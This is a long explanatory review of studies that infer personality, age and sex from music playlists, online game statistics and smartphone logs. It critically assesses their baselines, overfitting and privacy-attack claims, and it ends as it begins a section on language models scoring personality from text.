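Since the early 2000s, psychologists have linked openness to jazz and classical music, and extraversion to energetic mainstream styles. Gladstone and colleagues compared their spending results with those in *Musical Preferences Predict Personality* (Nave and colleagues, 2018) and found that the two were about equally accurate, although taste in music seems more personal than spending. Both were much less accurate than Facebook likes and posts.

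Gladstone and colleagues class music libraries as residue, like spending, and see the comparison as tentative evidence that residue reveals less than identity claims. The music half of this argument is weak because Nave and colleagues drew partly on Facebook likes for music, and liking a band in front of one's friends is as much an identity claim as any other like. The studies also used different people and different questionnaires. Gladstone and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research that collects several kinds of record from the same people.

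Playlists matter for privacy because many are public, so an attacker needs only a username. Cecconello, Conti and colleagues (*From Beats to Breaches*, 2026) tested such an attack on 739 Spotify users with about 14 public playlists each. They described each playlist with 111 numbers, such as averages for tempo, danceability and the popularity of the artists. The data came from an earlier study by Tricomi and colleagues (*All of Me*, 2024).

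The simpler models, similar to the method in *All of Me*, classified each playlist separately and averaged the results for each user. The most elaborate model linked any two playlists that shared a song, even if they belonged to different users, and adjusted each playlist's description based on the playlists linked to it. It then combined all of a user's playlists into one prediction. The table gives the best macro F1 score from the nine models for each attribute. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

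| Attribute | Best macro F1 | "Random" baseline in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Extraversion | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Neuroticism | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Age | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Sex | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Alcohol | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Smoking | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Sport | 0.35 | 0.16 |

The baseline makes the attack look much better than it is. Its scores did not vary between test groups, so it probably predicted the same class for everyone instead of guessing at random. Doing so gives a low macro F1, because every class except one scores zero. Random guesses that match how common each class is would score about 0.50 with two classes and 0.33 with three.

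If Cecconello and colleagues split each trait into low, middle and high, as is common, a score of 0.33 is chance. The simpler models scored between 0.26 and 0.39 on the five traits, which is barely different from chance. The elaborate model did better on conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism, but worse than chance on openness and agreeableness. Smoking must have had two classes, since giving everyone the same answer cannot score as high as 0.44 with three. Chance for smoking is therefore about 0.50. The best models for smoking and neuroticism each beat chance by 0.11, assuming three classes for neuroticism. Scores for age and sex are hard to compare with those for personality, because 0.38 across several age groups could be better than 0.44 across three levels of neuroticism.

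Cecconello and colleagues also tested a defence in which the platform adds decoy playlists chosen to mislead the attacker's model. One decoy per user cut the scores to 0.33 for conscientiousness, 0.31 for extraversion and 0.29 for neuroticism, which is roughly chance, again assuming three classes.

Cecconello and colleagues also did not test their playlist predictions against users' age and sex, as Gladstone's team did for spending, although the data set includes both. They compared the predictions only with the constant baseline and with other models of the same playlists. Women score higher than men on neuroticism on average, and musical taste varies with age, so a model could reach 0.44 for neuroticism by identifying young women from their playlists.

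## What does game play reveal?

An online game can log almost everything its players do, including each attack, purchase and chat message. Most of this is behavioural residue, left by players who are trying to win rather than describe themselves. That made games attractive to researchers who wanted a measure of personality that was hard to fake. But a game's rules and goals also push everyone towards the same behaviour. An introvert and an extravert who both want to win a match will make many of the same moves.

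### Early studies of role-playing games

For *Games as Personality Profiling Tools* (2011), van Lankveld, Spronck and colleagues built an adventure inside the role-playing game Neverwinter Nights. Forty-four people played it for up to an hour and took a long Big Five questionnaire. The software counted how often each player entered an area or chose a line of dialogue, which gave 275 variables per person.

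Some of the results are intuitive. More agreeable players thanked other characters and warned villagers that the lake was poisoned, and more conscientious players completed more side quests. The significant correlations ranged in size from about 0.25 to 0.55. Van Lankveld and colleagues concluded that they could accurately estimate a player's personality, but they did not test any predictions on new players.

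They also found 189 significant correlations out of 1,375 tested (275 variables times five traits). They reported this as 189 of the 275 variables, or 69%, being related to personality, but that counts a variable twice if it correlates with two traits. Openness had 101 of the significant correlations, conscientiousness 33, extraversion 24, neuroticism 16 and agreeableness 15.

Researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value, the probability of getting a result at least this strong when there is no real relation, is below 0.05. At that threshold, about 14 of the 275 variables should look significant for each trait by chance, which is roughly how many did for agreeableness and neuroticism. This study seems to have used a looser threshold. It counted correlations of 0.25 in either direction as significant, and with 44 players, one in ten unrelated variables would reach that size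 by chance, or about 27 per trait. Only openness clearly exceeds this, with 101 correlations, but these may largely reflect that more open players spent less time in the game and so had less time to do anything the software counted.

Spronck, Balemans and van Lankveld (2012), in *Player Profiling with Fallout 3*, repeated the experiment with a commercial game and 36 students. They used stepwise regression, which searches a long list of variables for those that best fit the scores. From 192 candidates, the procedure selected 23 to predict neuroticism, with an *R*² of 1.000, and 15 to predict openness, with an *R*² of 0.98. This is severe overfitting. Spronck and colleagues conceded that their correlations were "probably overfitting the data set" but still concluded that the game could provide a valid personality profile.

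A pattern is more convincing if it appears in both games. More neurotic players took longer to finish both Neverwinter Nights and Fallout 3. The evidence for openness is mixed, because more open players moved around less in Neverwinter Nights but more in Fallout 3. Spronck and colleagues explained both results by describing open players as fast explorers, but this explanation is hard to disprove because it fits both more and less movement.

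A later experiment used a modified version of Fallout: New Vegas and recorded players' emotional expressions as well as their actions. *Modeling Player Personality Factors from In-Game Behavior and Affective Expression* (2023) reports that some personality variables could be identified, while others could not be predicted or had "questionable correlations" that no theory would explain.

### What larger samples found

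Online games offered many more players. Nick Yee and other researchers turned to World of Warcraft, a role-playing game that had close to 11 million subscribers at the time. Its players spend months developing a character, which makes the character partly an identity claim. In one sample of 90 players, players' traits correlated with their characters' traits, except for extraversion. The characters were also more extraverted than their owners on average, so judging players by their characters' sociability would make many seem more outgoing than they are.

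Researchers compared 173 measures of play style with the five traits in a far larger sample, 6,373 players of the shooter Battlefield 3. Of the 865 correlations, 311 were significant at *p* < 0.05. Chance would produce about 43, so some of the relations were almost certainly real. But in a sample this large, a correlation of 0.025 is significant, and a relation that weak is useless for judging anyone. Researchers on the same project later concluded that personality was not significantly related to play style, presumably because the relations were so small.

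Tekofsky, Spronck and colleagues found in *Past Our Prime* that age, by contrast, was strongly related to how 10,416 Battlefield 3 players first played and to how their style developed. Older players were slower and performed worse. A model that appears to detect personality from this game could therefore be detecting age, as with the spending and playlist models.

Team games might reveal more about personality, because players choose roles that resemble social ones. *Personality and behavior in role based online games* describes significant correlations between the five traits and players' behaviour in League of Legends, where teams need both attackers and supporters. But a study of 208 adult players, described by Elyasi, VarastehNezhad and Taghiyareh (2026) in *MentalGame*, found no evidence for the obvious guess that support players are more agreeable than others.

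### An attack using public Dota 2 statistics

Most of these researchers had data that only a game's owner or an experimenter could collect. In *Attribute Inference Attacks in Online Multiplayer Video Games*, Tricomi, Facciolo and colleagues (2023) asked what a stranger could infer about players of Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. More than 70 million players had let tracking websites publish their match statistics to help them improve. Anyone who knows a player's handle can look up these statistics.

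The team recruited players through Facebook, Reddit, Discord and Telegram in late 2019. Respondents logged in with their gaming accounts, which linked their answers to their game statistics, and completed a ten-item personality questionnaire with two statements per trait. After removing invalid answers and inactive players, the team had 484 people, who had played 26,241 matches in about a month. The researchers grouped the scores for each trait into low, medium and high.

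Their simplest attack used 187 features that summarised each person's month, such as the average length of a match and the share of messages that were chat. A more elaborate one used statistics from a single match. It also used features based on the researchers' knowledge of the game, such as counts of slang, laughter and messages containing only a question mark, which Dota 2 players regard as highly provocative. The table gives macro F1 scores, as in the playlist study.

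| Attribute | Random guessing | A month's totals, best of four models | One match, with expert features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Extraversion | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Agreeableness | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Neuroticism | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Sex | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Age | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Occupation | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

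With the monthly totals, the models did not significantly beat random guessing on conscientiousness, extraversion or agreeableness. They were better at predicting sex and whether someone had a job.

The paper reports identical best scores for openness and neuroticism, the two traits that look like exceptions. Both scores come from decision trees and are listed as 40.76 with a standard deviation of 6.80. Such an exact match is very unlikely, so one of the entries may be a copying error. The random guesses for these traits also happened to score slightly below chance, at 0.30 rather than about 0.33.

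Strangely, predictions from one match were better than predictions from a month's totals for all five traits, though some of the margins were small. The larger number of training examples (11,117 matches instead of 484 people) may have helped, but the matches came from the same 484 people, so the model had no more personalities to learn from. Without the expert features, predictions from one match were no better than guessing for any trait. Tricomi and colleagues credit their knowledge of the game for the improvement. That may be right, but the version with expert features also limited each player to 30 matches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the features.

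### Comparing the headline results with simple guesses

A single match can be unrepresentative, so the researchers also averaged the model's predictions over up to 30 matches per player. They reported these results as accuracy, the share of players classified correctly, so the baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the most common class.

The researchers then counted a prediction as correct if the true class was either the model's first or second choice. They reasoned that someone selling personal data might be satisfied with predictions that are rarely completely wrong. But with only three classes, a second guess helps a great deal, so the fair comparison is to guess the two most common classes for every player. The baselines in this table are calculated from the class shares among all 484 players.

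| Attribute | Accuracy, 30 matches | Most common class | First or second choice correct | Two most common classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 51% | 56% | 78% | 81% |
| Conscientiousness | 53% | 39% | 80% | 76% |
| Extraversion | 54% | 47% | 82% | 79% |
| Agreeableness | 51% | 60% | 77% | 81% |
| Neuroticism | 56% | 54% | 81% | 81% |
| Age | 67% | 54% | 89% | 87% |
| Purchase habits | 69% | 61% | 96% | 89% |

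For openness and agreeableness, the attacker would have been right more often by ignoring the matches and guessing that everyone scored high. The model barely beat the baseline for neuroticism, but it clearly did so for conscientiousness, by 14 percentage points, and for extraversion, by 6 or 7. Allowing a second choice made accuracy much higher but reduced the advantage over the baseline, and the model still did worse than the baseline for openness and agreeableness. Tricomi and colleagues nevertheless called this the only method that gave usable results for those two traits.

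The models' accuracy may be low partly because the researchers tuned them for macro F1, which gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. A model tuned this way will sometimes predict low openness even though only 19% of players are low, and this can lower its accuracy. Predicting high openness for everyone would score a macro F1 of only 0.24, well below the 0.44 from one match. The model's predictions may therefore contain some information about openness and still be less accurate than a constant guess. The class shares in the test groups may also have differed somewhat from those in the whole sample, since each group had fewer than a hundred players. The accuracy figures are still not evidence of a successful attack, because an attacker who wanted accuracy would have tuned for it.

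Some of the gain for conscientiousness may also come from telling teenagers from people in their late twenties. The model could infer age, and people tend to become more conscientious as they move from their teens into adulthood. Tricomi and colleagues did not compare their trait predictions with those of a model that used only age and sex, so their results don't rule out this explanation.

In another version of the attack, the researchers looked for one kind of player and tuned the model for precision. This is more realistic for an attacker who has millions of profiles to search and does not mind missing most of the targets. The paper's abstract mentions precision of up to 98%, but the results vary a lot in what they mean:

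- Precision was 90% for "purchasers", players who ever buy things in the game. But 89% of all the players were purchasers. Recall was 98%, so the model was flagging nearly everybody.
- For players aged 13 to 18, precision was nearly perfect and recall was 47%. Only 13% of the players were that young, so this is a large improvement, although it amounts to about five correctly identified teenagers in a test group of about 81.
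- For purchasers with a job, precision was 86%. No more than 43% of the players could belong to this group, because only 43% had a job.
- For introverts, meaning players with low extraversion, precision was 76% and recall 73%, compared with a 47% share of the sample.

The introvert result is the study's best evidence that game play reveals personality. Among 100 players like those in the study, about 47 would be introverts, and the model would flag about 45 people as introverts, 34 of them correctly. This accuracy seems suspiciously high. If scores and predictions follow bell curves, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, while predictions from Facebook likes reached 0.40 for extraversion with more than a hundred times as many people. The researchers repeated the procedure five times, but always with players from the same group of 484. The result needs to be replicated with new players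 before anyone relies on it.

### Are people who play on Thursdays less conscientious?

Before building any models, Tricomi and colleagues looked for correlations between the features and the personal attributes. As one would expect, extraverts used the chat more. The researchers also reported an unexpected correlation, that people who played on Thursdays were less conscientious.

The problem here is multiple testing. Comparing 187 features with five traits means 935 tests. At a threshold of *p* < 0.01, about nine should pass by chance even if Dota 2 has nothing to do with personality. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be more than 99.9%. A fluke involving some day of the week is especially easy to find because each day can be a separate feature. Someone who sees only the Thursday result, and not the hundreds of tests that failed, will naturally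 take it for a discovery.

An appendix to the paper lists how many numerical features were related to each trait at *p* < 0.01: thirteen for extraversion, two each for agreeableness and neuroticism, and none for openness or conscientiousness. Chance would give about two per trait. So the link between extraversion and in-game behaviour looks real, while the results for the other traits at this threshold are what one would expect from noise. The count also contradicts the main text, which reports the Thursday finding as passing *p* < 0.01.

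About nine features per trait would pass the looser threshold of 0.05 by chance. Extraversion had 27 and neuroticism 22, so neuroticism may have some weak relation to play as well. Conscientiousness had eight. These counts are only a rough guide because many of the features overlap. If one measure of chat happens to correlate with a trait, several others probably will too.

The researchers could have corrected for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here would require *p* to be below about 0.00001. This strict threshold would also remove some real but weak relations. Alternatively, they could have checked the strongest correlations in a new sample, which would need only a handful of tests and in which most flukes would disappear.

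Testing single matches makes the problem worse. The appendix lists many more significant correlations in the match data, including 70 for neuroticism, but the analysis appears to treat 26,241 matches as if each came from a different person. Someone who played 200 matches then counts as 200 people with identical personalities. With a sample that large, a correlation of 0.016 would be significant at *p* < 0.01. The correlations between single-match features and traits were mostly below 0.1, which Tricomi and colleagues took to mean that attacks on personality might not work very well.

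### How easily could a stranger get the data?

Match statistics are public, but an attacker also needs questionnaire scores from some players to build the model. Tricomi and colleagues argue that these scores are easy to collect in the Dota 2 community, because two earlier surveys announced on popular message boards received about 30,000 and 8,000 responses. An attacker could also use the known identities of professional players, or find players who use the same handle on social media.

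Eisele and Apruzzese (2024) followed this up in *Hey Players, there is a problem…* with a survey that asked gamers about their demographics, gaming experience and preferences. In a later post on a PC gaming forum, the researchers told respondents that the survey's real purpose had been to find out how exposed certain gaming communities were to attribute inference, a threat they called "subtle". The survey is evidence about whether strangers can collect the data they need for an attack, not about how accurately they could then infer someone's personality.

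Hiding the statistics would be the obvious defence, but players want them to be public, partly to learn from better players and partly to get noticed by professional teams. Tricomi and colleagues suggest that tracking sites could let people show only their most recent matches, or show their profiles only to friends. Neither option offers complete protection, because a match has ten players and someone who hides their own record may still appear in the records of the other nine.

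Some games reveal much more than Dota 2 does about attributes other than personality. Nair, Munilla Garrido and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design*, had 50 people play an innocent-looking escape-room game in virtual reality. Within a few minutes, their program had accurately inferred more than 25 attributes, including height, wingspan, age and gender. A headset that tracks a player's head and hands measures height and wingspan almost directly, but no comparable measurement exists for agreeableness.

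### Games designed to measure personality

If ordinary games reveal little because they give players few chances to show their traits, a game built to measure those traits might do better. Psychologists call this approach stealth assessment. The designer can give every player the same choice, such as whether to give something up to help a stranger. Players may also find it harder to make themselves look good when they don't know which choices count.

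Elyasi and colleagues list 26 publications on game-based personality assessment from 2019 to 2023. Most used the Big Five and games the researchers had made themselves. Fourteen looked for statistical relations between behaviour and traits, five turned questionnaire items into game situations, and only three used machine learning. Correlations alone don't show how well behaviour predicts traits in players outside the sample.

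Games that turn questionnaire items into situations can agree well with a questionnaire, partly because they have become questionnaires themselves. A player who chooses between talking to a crowd of villagers and walking past them is more or less answering a question about sociability. Elyasi and colleagues say that a fantasy game by Haizel and others, with only 12 decisions, estimated personality more accurately than a questionnaire did. But questionnaire scores are usually the standard of accuracy, so the claim is hard to interpret without a third measure of the same people.

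Games may be better suited to measuring characteristics narrower than the Big Five. *Profiling personality traits with games* links players' use of hints, and their ratings of their own performance after a level, to the need for cognition (how much someone enjoys thinking) and self-esteem. These behaviours are close to the characteristics they are supposed to indicate. Elyasi and colleagues also mention a study in which games measured cognitive abilities more accurately than personality. This is unsurprising, since solving a puzzle requires cognitive ability but not a particular personality trait such as conscientiousness.

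Their own project, a mobile game meant to identify people suited to software development, shows how hard such games can be to design. They dropped a story-based prototype because players chose whatever would lead to the ending they wanted, which revealed little about how they solved problems. A tower-defence prototype had a different problem, as many people spent much of the session working out the rules.

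The final version combined several genres and reached 97% precision and 94% accuracy. Suitable candidates won more of the puzzle games, took on more side challenges and gave up less often. The researchers defined suitability by a preference for thinking over feeling on the Myers-Briggs questionnaire and by work habits such as managing time, so these figures are not evidence about the Big Five. As with the Dota 2 purchasers, the 97% also means little without knowing what share of players were suitable.

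### Does the player get a chance to show the trait?

With human players, researchers can never be sure whether a poor prediction is due to the model, the game or the questionnaire. Lu, Yuan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Asking*, avoided this problem by using artificial players whose traits they set themselves. The game was a shooter in which the player dodges bullets, and each artificial player had a value between 0 and 1 for dodging, collecting, aggression and skill. A skill of 0.6 meant that the player used a special ability in 60% of the situations that called for it. These traits are much narrower than the Big Five traits and each directly controls behaviour, so this is about as easy as trait inference can get.

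Lu and colleagues trained a regression model on 210 sessions and tested it on another 90. Its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, a measure that compares the order of two sets of scores instead of their exact values. The language model GPT-5.6-sol reached 0.70 using a written record of each session and a library of examples for comparison. Both models were some way from perfect, even though the true scores had no noise and the traits themselves generated the behaviour.

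Collecting was the hardest to infer, with a correlation of 0.43 for the language model, because rewards appeared only when a player destroyed an enemy. Players who rarely fought had almost nothing to collect, however keen they were. When Lu and colleagues built a level that supplied rewards to everyone, the same language model reached 0.92, and every other method they tried on that level scored at least 0.84. Recording the options that players turned down also helped. When the researchers deleted those options, the language model's correlation for skill fell from 0.74 to 0.59, because it could no longer distinguish players who declined to use an ability from those who never had the opportunity.

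Much the same could happen to human players in a game like Dota 2. Someone who never helps a teammate may be disagreeable, or may have played a role that gave few chances to help. Public match statistics mostly record what a player did, so a model would need to reconstruct the situation to distinguish the two. This might be one reason extraversion had the clearest relation to the Dota 2 features, since people can show it in the chat in any match.

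Lu and colleagues also ran a pilot with 12 people. Each played tailored levels, one based on their earlier play and another on a questionnaire. The language model rated every participant's ability higher on the level based on play. But the model was in effect evaluating its own work, and nobody knew the participants' true abilities, so the pilot cannot show whether the 0.70 from artificial players would hold for people.

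## What do smartphone logs reveal?

People take their phones almost everywhere, so phone logs cover far more of a person's life than data from one game or one bank account. The logs can include calls, journeys, photos, music and the hours when the phone is not in use, and nearly all of this is behavioural residue. If predictions were weak mainly because the data covered too little of a person's life, phone logs should predict personality clearly better than spending records do.

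### What a month of phone use predicted

*Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (Stachl, Au and colleagues, 2020) combined three studies run in Munich between 2014 and 2018. The 624 volunteers installed an Android app that logged what they did on their phones for 30 days and recorded about 25 million events in total. The app collected details such as the time of a call or the length of a text message, but never the content. The volunteers also answered a 300-item questionnaire covering the five traits and 30 facets, whereas the British spending study had only two statements per trait.

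The researchers extracted thousands of features from the logs and used 1,821 of them. They tuned their models within each round of cross-validation. Random forests did better on average than linear models, and the figures below are from the random forests.

The abstract gives median correlations of 0.37 for traits and 0.40 for facets. These match the results for the most predictable trait, extraversion, and the most predictable facet, sociableness, so they are not typical of all the traits and facets. Stachl and colleagues divided the volunteers into ten parts in ten different ways, which gave 100 test groups of about 62 people, and took the median of the 100 correlations for each trait or facet.

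The correlation was 0.31 for conscientiousness and 0.29 for openness. For the other two traits, agreeableness and emotional stability, the models did not do significantly better than guessing the average for everyone. Agreeableness had a correlation of 0.05, and the models could not predict any of its six facets either. They did predict two facets of emotional stability, self-consciousness (0.32) and carefreeness (0.22). In total, the models predicted 20 of the 35 traits and facets.

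Most facets were harder to predict than traits, although the abstract's figures suggest the opposite. Within extraversion, for example, sociableness reached 0.40, but friendliness only 0.24, and cheerfulness was not predicted successfully (0.16).

Stachl and colleagues describe their accuracy as similar to the 0.34 that an earlier meta-analysis found for digital footprints, but that comparison covers only their successful models. Accuracy averages 0.32 across the three traits those models predicted, and including agreeableness lowers the average to about 0.25. A model based on Facebook likes predicted all five traits at about 0.3 or better, but it was trained on data from more than 50,000 people, so the phone models might improve with a sample of that size.

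With a correlation of 0.37, a model puts two random people in the right order of extraversion about 62% of the time. This is clearly better than the spending results, but a month of phone use still doesn't explain most of the differences in extraversion.

### Which behaviours carried the signal?

The features fell into six classes, and Stachl and colleagues refitted the models on every combination of classes to see how much each class added. The figures are the change in variance explained, averaged across the five traits.

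| Class of behaviour | Change in variance explained (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Communication and social behaviour | +2.7 |
| App use | +1.4 |
| Daytime and night-time activity | +1.3 |
| Overall phone activity | +0.6 |
| Music | +0.1 |
| Mobility | −0.1 |

The mobility features, such as how far people travelled from their usual places, did not improve the personality estimates, even though location is among the most sensitive data a phone holds.

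Extraverts made more outgoing calls, and calls at night were among the best predictors of extraversion. Conscientious people started and stopped using their phones earlier in the day, kept more regular nights and used weather apps more. The model also predicted a greater love of order for people whose phones were, on average, more than 60% charged when unplugged. Open people took more photos and read less sports news. Stachl and colleagues warn against generalising these individual links beyond their sample.

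Call logs are useful for judging extraversion because making a call usually means choosing to talk to somebody. A log shows how often a person makes calls, to how many people, and at what hours, but not whether the caller was kind. These records come close to a count of the outgoing, talkative behaviour covered by extraversion questionnaires.

The self-consciousness model relied on almost the same features as the extraversion models, including calls at night and the number of outgoing calls. It may therefore have measured how comfortable people are in company more than how prone they are to worry.

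Men probably read more sports news than women, so the openness models might partly have estimated the user's sex. Stachl and colleagues cannot rule this out, because they left age, sex and education out of their models and compared the predictions only with guessing the average score.

### The pooled results

*Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, Elhai and Montag, 2023) pooled 21 studies averaging 387 participants each. The table compares its results with those from Munich.

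| Trait | Pooled correlation (95% confidence interval) | Munich study |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.25 (0.15 to 0.35) | 0.29 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.23 (0.16 to 0.31) | 0.31 |
| Extraversion | 0.35 (0.27 to 0.44) | 0.37 |
| Agreeableness | 0.24 (0.14 to 0.34) | 0.05 (failed) |
| Neuroticism | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.32) | Failed |

Only four of the 21 studies contributed results from predictive models to the pooled figures. For the other 17, Marengo and colleagues used the strongest correlation between the trait and any single feature, ignoring its sign, because they considered it the best available approximation to what a model using all the features would achieve. The pooled figures therefore do not estimate how well a model predicts the traits of new people.

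It may be too low, because a model can combine many weak signals, or too high, because some correlations arise by chance. With 100 participants and 20 features unrelated to a trait, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.2, positive or negative. Chance could therefore account for much of the 0.24 for agreeableness.

Small studies also tended to report larger correlations than big ones, which is a sign of publication bias. After Marengo and colleagues removed outliers, this pattern remained significant only for agreeableness and neuroticism, the same two traits that the Munich models failed to predict. The pooled result for extraversion looks more trustworthy, partly because the Munich models produced nearly the same figure out of sample.

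The four studies with predictive models had correlations 0.24 to 0.32 higher for every trait except neuroticism, where the difference was not significant. These differences are weak evidence that good models do far better than 0.25. The difference for agreeableness was 0.27 even though the Munich study was one of the four, so the other three must have reported much higher figures. Two of those three came from a single 2018 paper, which Stachl and colleagues list among those that probably overestimated their accuracy.

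Marengo and colleagues also found that correlations with extraversion were 0.14 higher in studies that used call and text logs. This was the only significant result among 15 comparisons of data types, and about one would be expected by chance. The result is believable mainly because the Munich study found the same thing using a different method.

### Why did early studies look so much better?

In 2013 it seemed possible to predict all five traits from phone logs. De Montjoye, Quoidbach and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting personality using novel mobile phone-based metrics*, sorted people into three classes per trait and reported a mean accuracy "42% better than random", with a best result of 61%. The 42% is relative to chance, so if guessing is right a third of the time, their predictions were right about 47% of the time. The result was alarming as well as impressive because they used only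 standard logs that every phone company has.

Mønsted, Mollgaard and Mathiesen (2018), in *Phone-based metric as a predictor for basic personality traits*, tried similar features on a much larger sample. The Technical University of Denmark had given phones to 730 new students in 2013 and collected their calls, texts, locations, Facebook contacts and face-to-face meetings over 24 months. Mønsted and colleagues kept the 636 students who seemed to use the phone as their main one. They too divided each trait into thirds, but could predict only extraversion. Their model was right roughly 45% of the time, compared with 33% for always guessing the most common class, a relative improvement of 35.6%. If scores and predictions follow bell curves, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4, close to the Munich result.

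To find out why the earlier results were so much higher, they reran the analysis on a small public data set with 38 usable participants and chose the features in two ways. The safe way used only the training data in each round of cross-validation. The other, modelled on the 2013 procedure, chose the features and tuned the model using data from all participants. The table gives the improvement, in per cent, over always predicting the most common class.

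| Trait | 38 people, chosen using everyone | 38 people, chosen safely | 636 people, chosen using everyone | 636 people, chosen safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 35 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Conscientiousness | 17 | 5 | −2 | −1 |
| Extraversion | 49 | −9 | 37 | 36 |
| Agreeableness | 18 | −5 | 8 | 0 |
| Neuroticism | 37 | 13 | 6 | −1 |

Among the 38 people, the unsafe method made every trait look predictable. With the safe method, the gains mostly vanished, and all the small-sample results were too uncertain (17 to 20 percentage points either way) to mean much. Among the 636, accuracy for extraversion was about the same with either method, but the unsafe method gave three other traits small gains that were probably spurious. Mønsted and colleagues concluded that the earlier high accuracy was likely due to overfitting, which can happen when there are few people and many features.

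When chosen safely, the extraversion model improved from −9% with 38 people to 36% with 636, because it had more examples to learn from. Larger samples therefore don't make phone models worse, but they do reduce the exaggeration in reported results. These two effects may explain why larger Facebook studies reported higher correlations than smaller ones, while larger phone studies reported lower ones. The Facebook samples were often big enough for further examples to matter more than luck, but many phone samples were not.

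The Danish team's conclusions became more cautious between preprint and publication. In the preprint of the same title, Mønsted, Mollgaard and Mathiesen (2016) described neuroticism as expressed in the phone data "to some degree". The published version makes such a claim only for extraversion. It also reports that some other combinations of the 44 questionnaire answers were more predictable than the Big Five scores. The most predictable combinations still mainly reflected extraversion, often mixed with low neuroticism, so phone data seem to reflect something like social confidence, which fits the self-consciousness result from Munich.

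Marengo and colleagues left both studies out of their averages because the studies predicted classes instead of scores. This excluded an optimistic result, but also one of the largest studies to find that four of the five traits could barely be predicted.

Some small studies still report high scores. In *Personality Trait Inference Via Mobile Phone Sensors*, Sze, Herrero and Garriga (2024) used walking, cycling, driving and stair-climbing data from the iPhones of 144 students at the London School of Economics. They split each trait at the median, reported F1 scores of up to 0.78 (for extraversion), and concluded that activity data can "reliably" predict personality.

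Sze and colleagues' own results give reason for doubt. If the data are normally distributed, a score of 0.78 on two equal classes would correspond to a correlation of nearly 0.8, and a model that good should score about 0.6 when the same people are divided into three classes. The three-class models for extraversion scored 0.39, where chance is about 0.33. A different algorithm scored only 0.61 on the two-class version. Sze and colleagues also selected from 83 features before they cross-validated the final models, apparently using all the students. The Danish team had shown that this mistake greatly inflates results in small samples.

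### Would the models work on other people?

An advertiser or insurer would want to use these models on customers in another city, several years later. The studies above did not attempt that test, which is harder than cross-validation.

Some of their features would not work in other settings. One of the best predictors of a sense of duty in the Munich study was time spent in the app for Munich's public transport, which would help little in predicting the trait in Hamburg. The Danish extraversion model used the number of contacts students made in their first three months and their number of Facebook friends, which both made sense for first-year students in 2013. Calls could also become less predictive if sociable people move to messaging apps, though the Munich models did include WhatsApp use.

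The samples were also young and educated. The Munich volunteers were 23.6 years old on average, and 91% had finished the most academic type of secondary school. The London students scored well above a large British sample on openness and well below it on neuroticism. Sze and colleagues question whether their findings apply to the general population.

Volunteering adds some further selection, though not much. Schödel, Reiter and colleagues (2026), in *Person-related selection bias in mobile sensing research*, used two panel studies to compare people who were willing to let researchers track their phones with people who were not. Younger people, men, and those high in openness or low in neuroticism were more willing. The differences were small to moderate, and about as large as in online surveys. They might still make neuroticism a little harder to study, because people high in it are less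 likely to take part.

*Deep Beats, Deep Thoughts?* describes a better sample of 850 German adults aged 18 to 65, chosen to match the population on age, education, income and other characteristics. They used the same logging app as the Munich volunteers for three or six months, starting in May 2020. That study predicted cognitive ability from music, but researchers could take a model fitted to the Munich volunteers and run it unchanged on people like these. If the extraversion correlation stayed near 0.37, the case for real-world use would be much stronger. A drop would be harder to interpret, because the pandemic changed how often people went out and whom they called.

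Recent work has often predicted life outcomes directly, without estimating traits first. *Everyday Smartphone Behaviors Predict Life Outcomes* used a representative German sample of 752 people to predict 42 outcomes in their personal and social lives, and phone-based models did better than Big Five scores. A company interested in one of those outcomes may therefore have little reason to estimate personality.

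Mood is also hard to predict from phone data. *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, from September 2026, found that adding phone data to each person's own average improved predictions of negative mood only modestly, and did not significantly improve predictions of positive mood. Neuroticism is largely a tendency towards negative moods, so it is not surprising that phone data predicts it poorly.

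Stachl and colleagues called their results a conservative estimate and expected that microphones, longer records and the content of messages would "almost certainly" improve accuracy. That is plausible, especially for content. *SensorPersona* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write descriptions of people from sensor data, including speech. The study had 1,580 hours of recordings but only 20 participants. With 20 people, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.66, so a study of this size could not establish whether richer data improve predictions of the Big Five.

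People's phone habits are evidently regular and distinctive, so a lack of stable behaviour is not what limits the personality models. *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* analysed 28,692 days of phone use from 780 people. After training on six days per person, a model that used only the time spent on each app picked out the right person from the 780 with 38.5% accuracy, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. But a model can recognise someone by a rare combination of apps, such as a particular bank, bus company and chess game, and that combination may have nothing to do with how agreeable or anxious the person is.

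## Can AI language models read personality from what people write?

Nearly every predictor so far needed volunteers who had filled in a questionnaire. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work without them because they have already learned from an enormous amount of text, including psychology textbooks and people's descriptions of themselves. They also follow written instructions, called prompts, so anyone can paste in a stranger's posts and ask for five trait scores. Researchers call this zero-shot inference because the model gets no examples with known answers.

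The prompt can be very simple. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, told the model to act as a social psychologist, read a text and score its writer on each trait from −0.5 (does not apply) to +0.5 (applies). The best correlations between these scores and the writers' self-reports were between 0.25 and 0.29.

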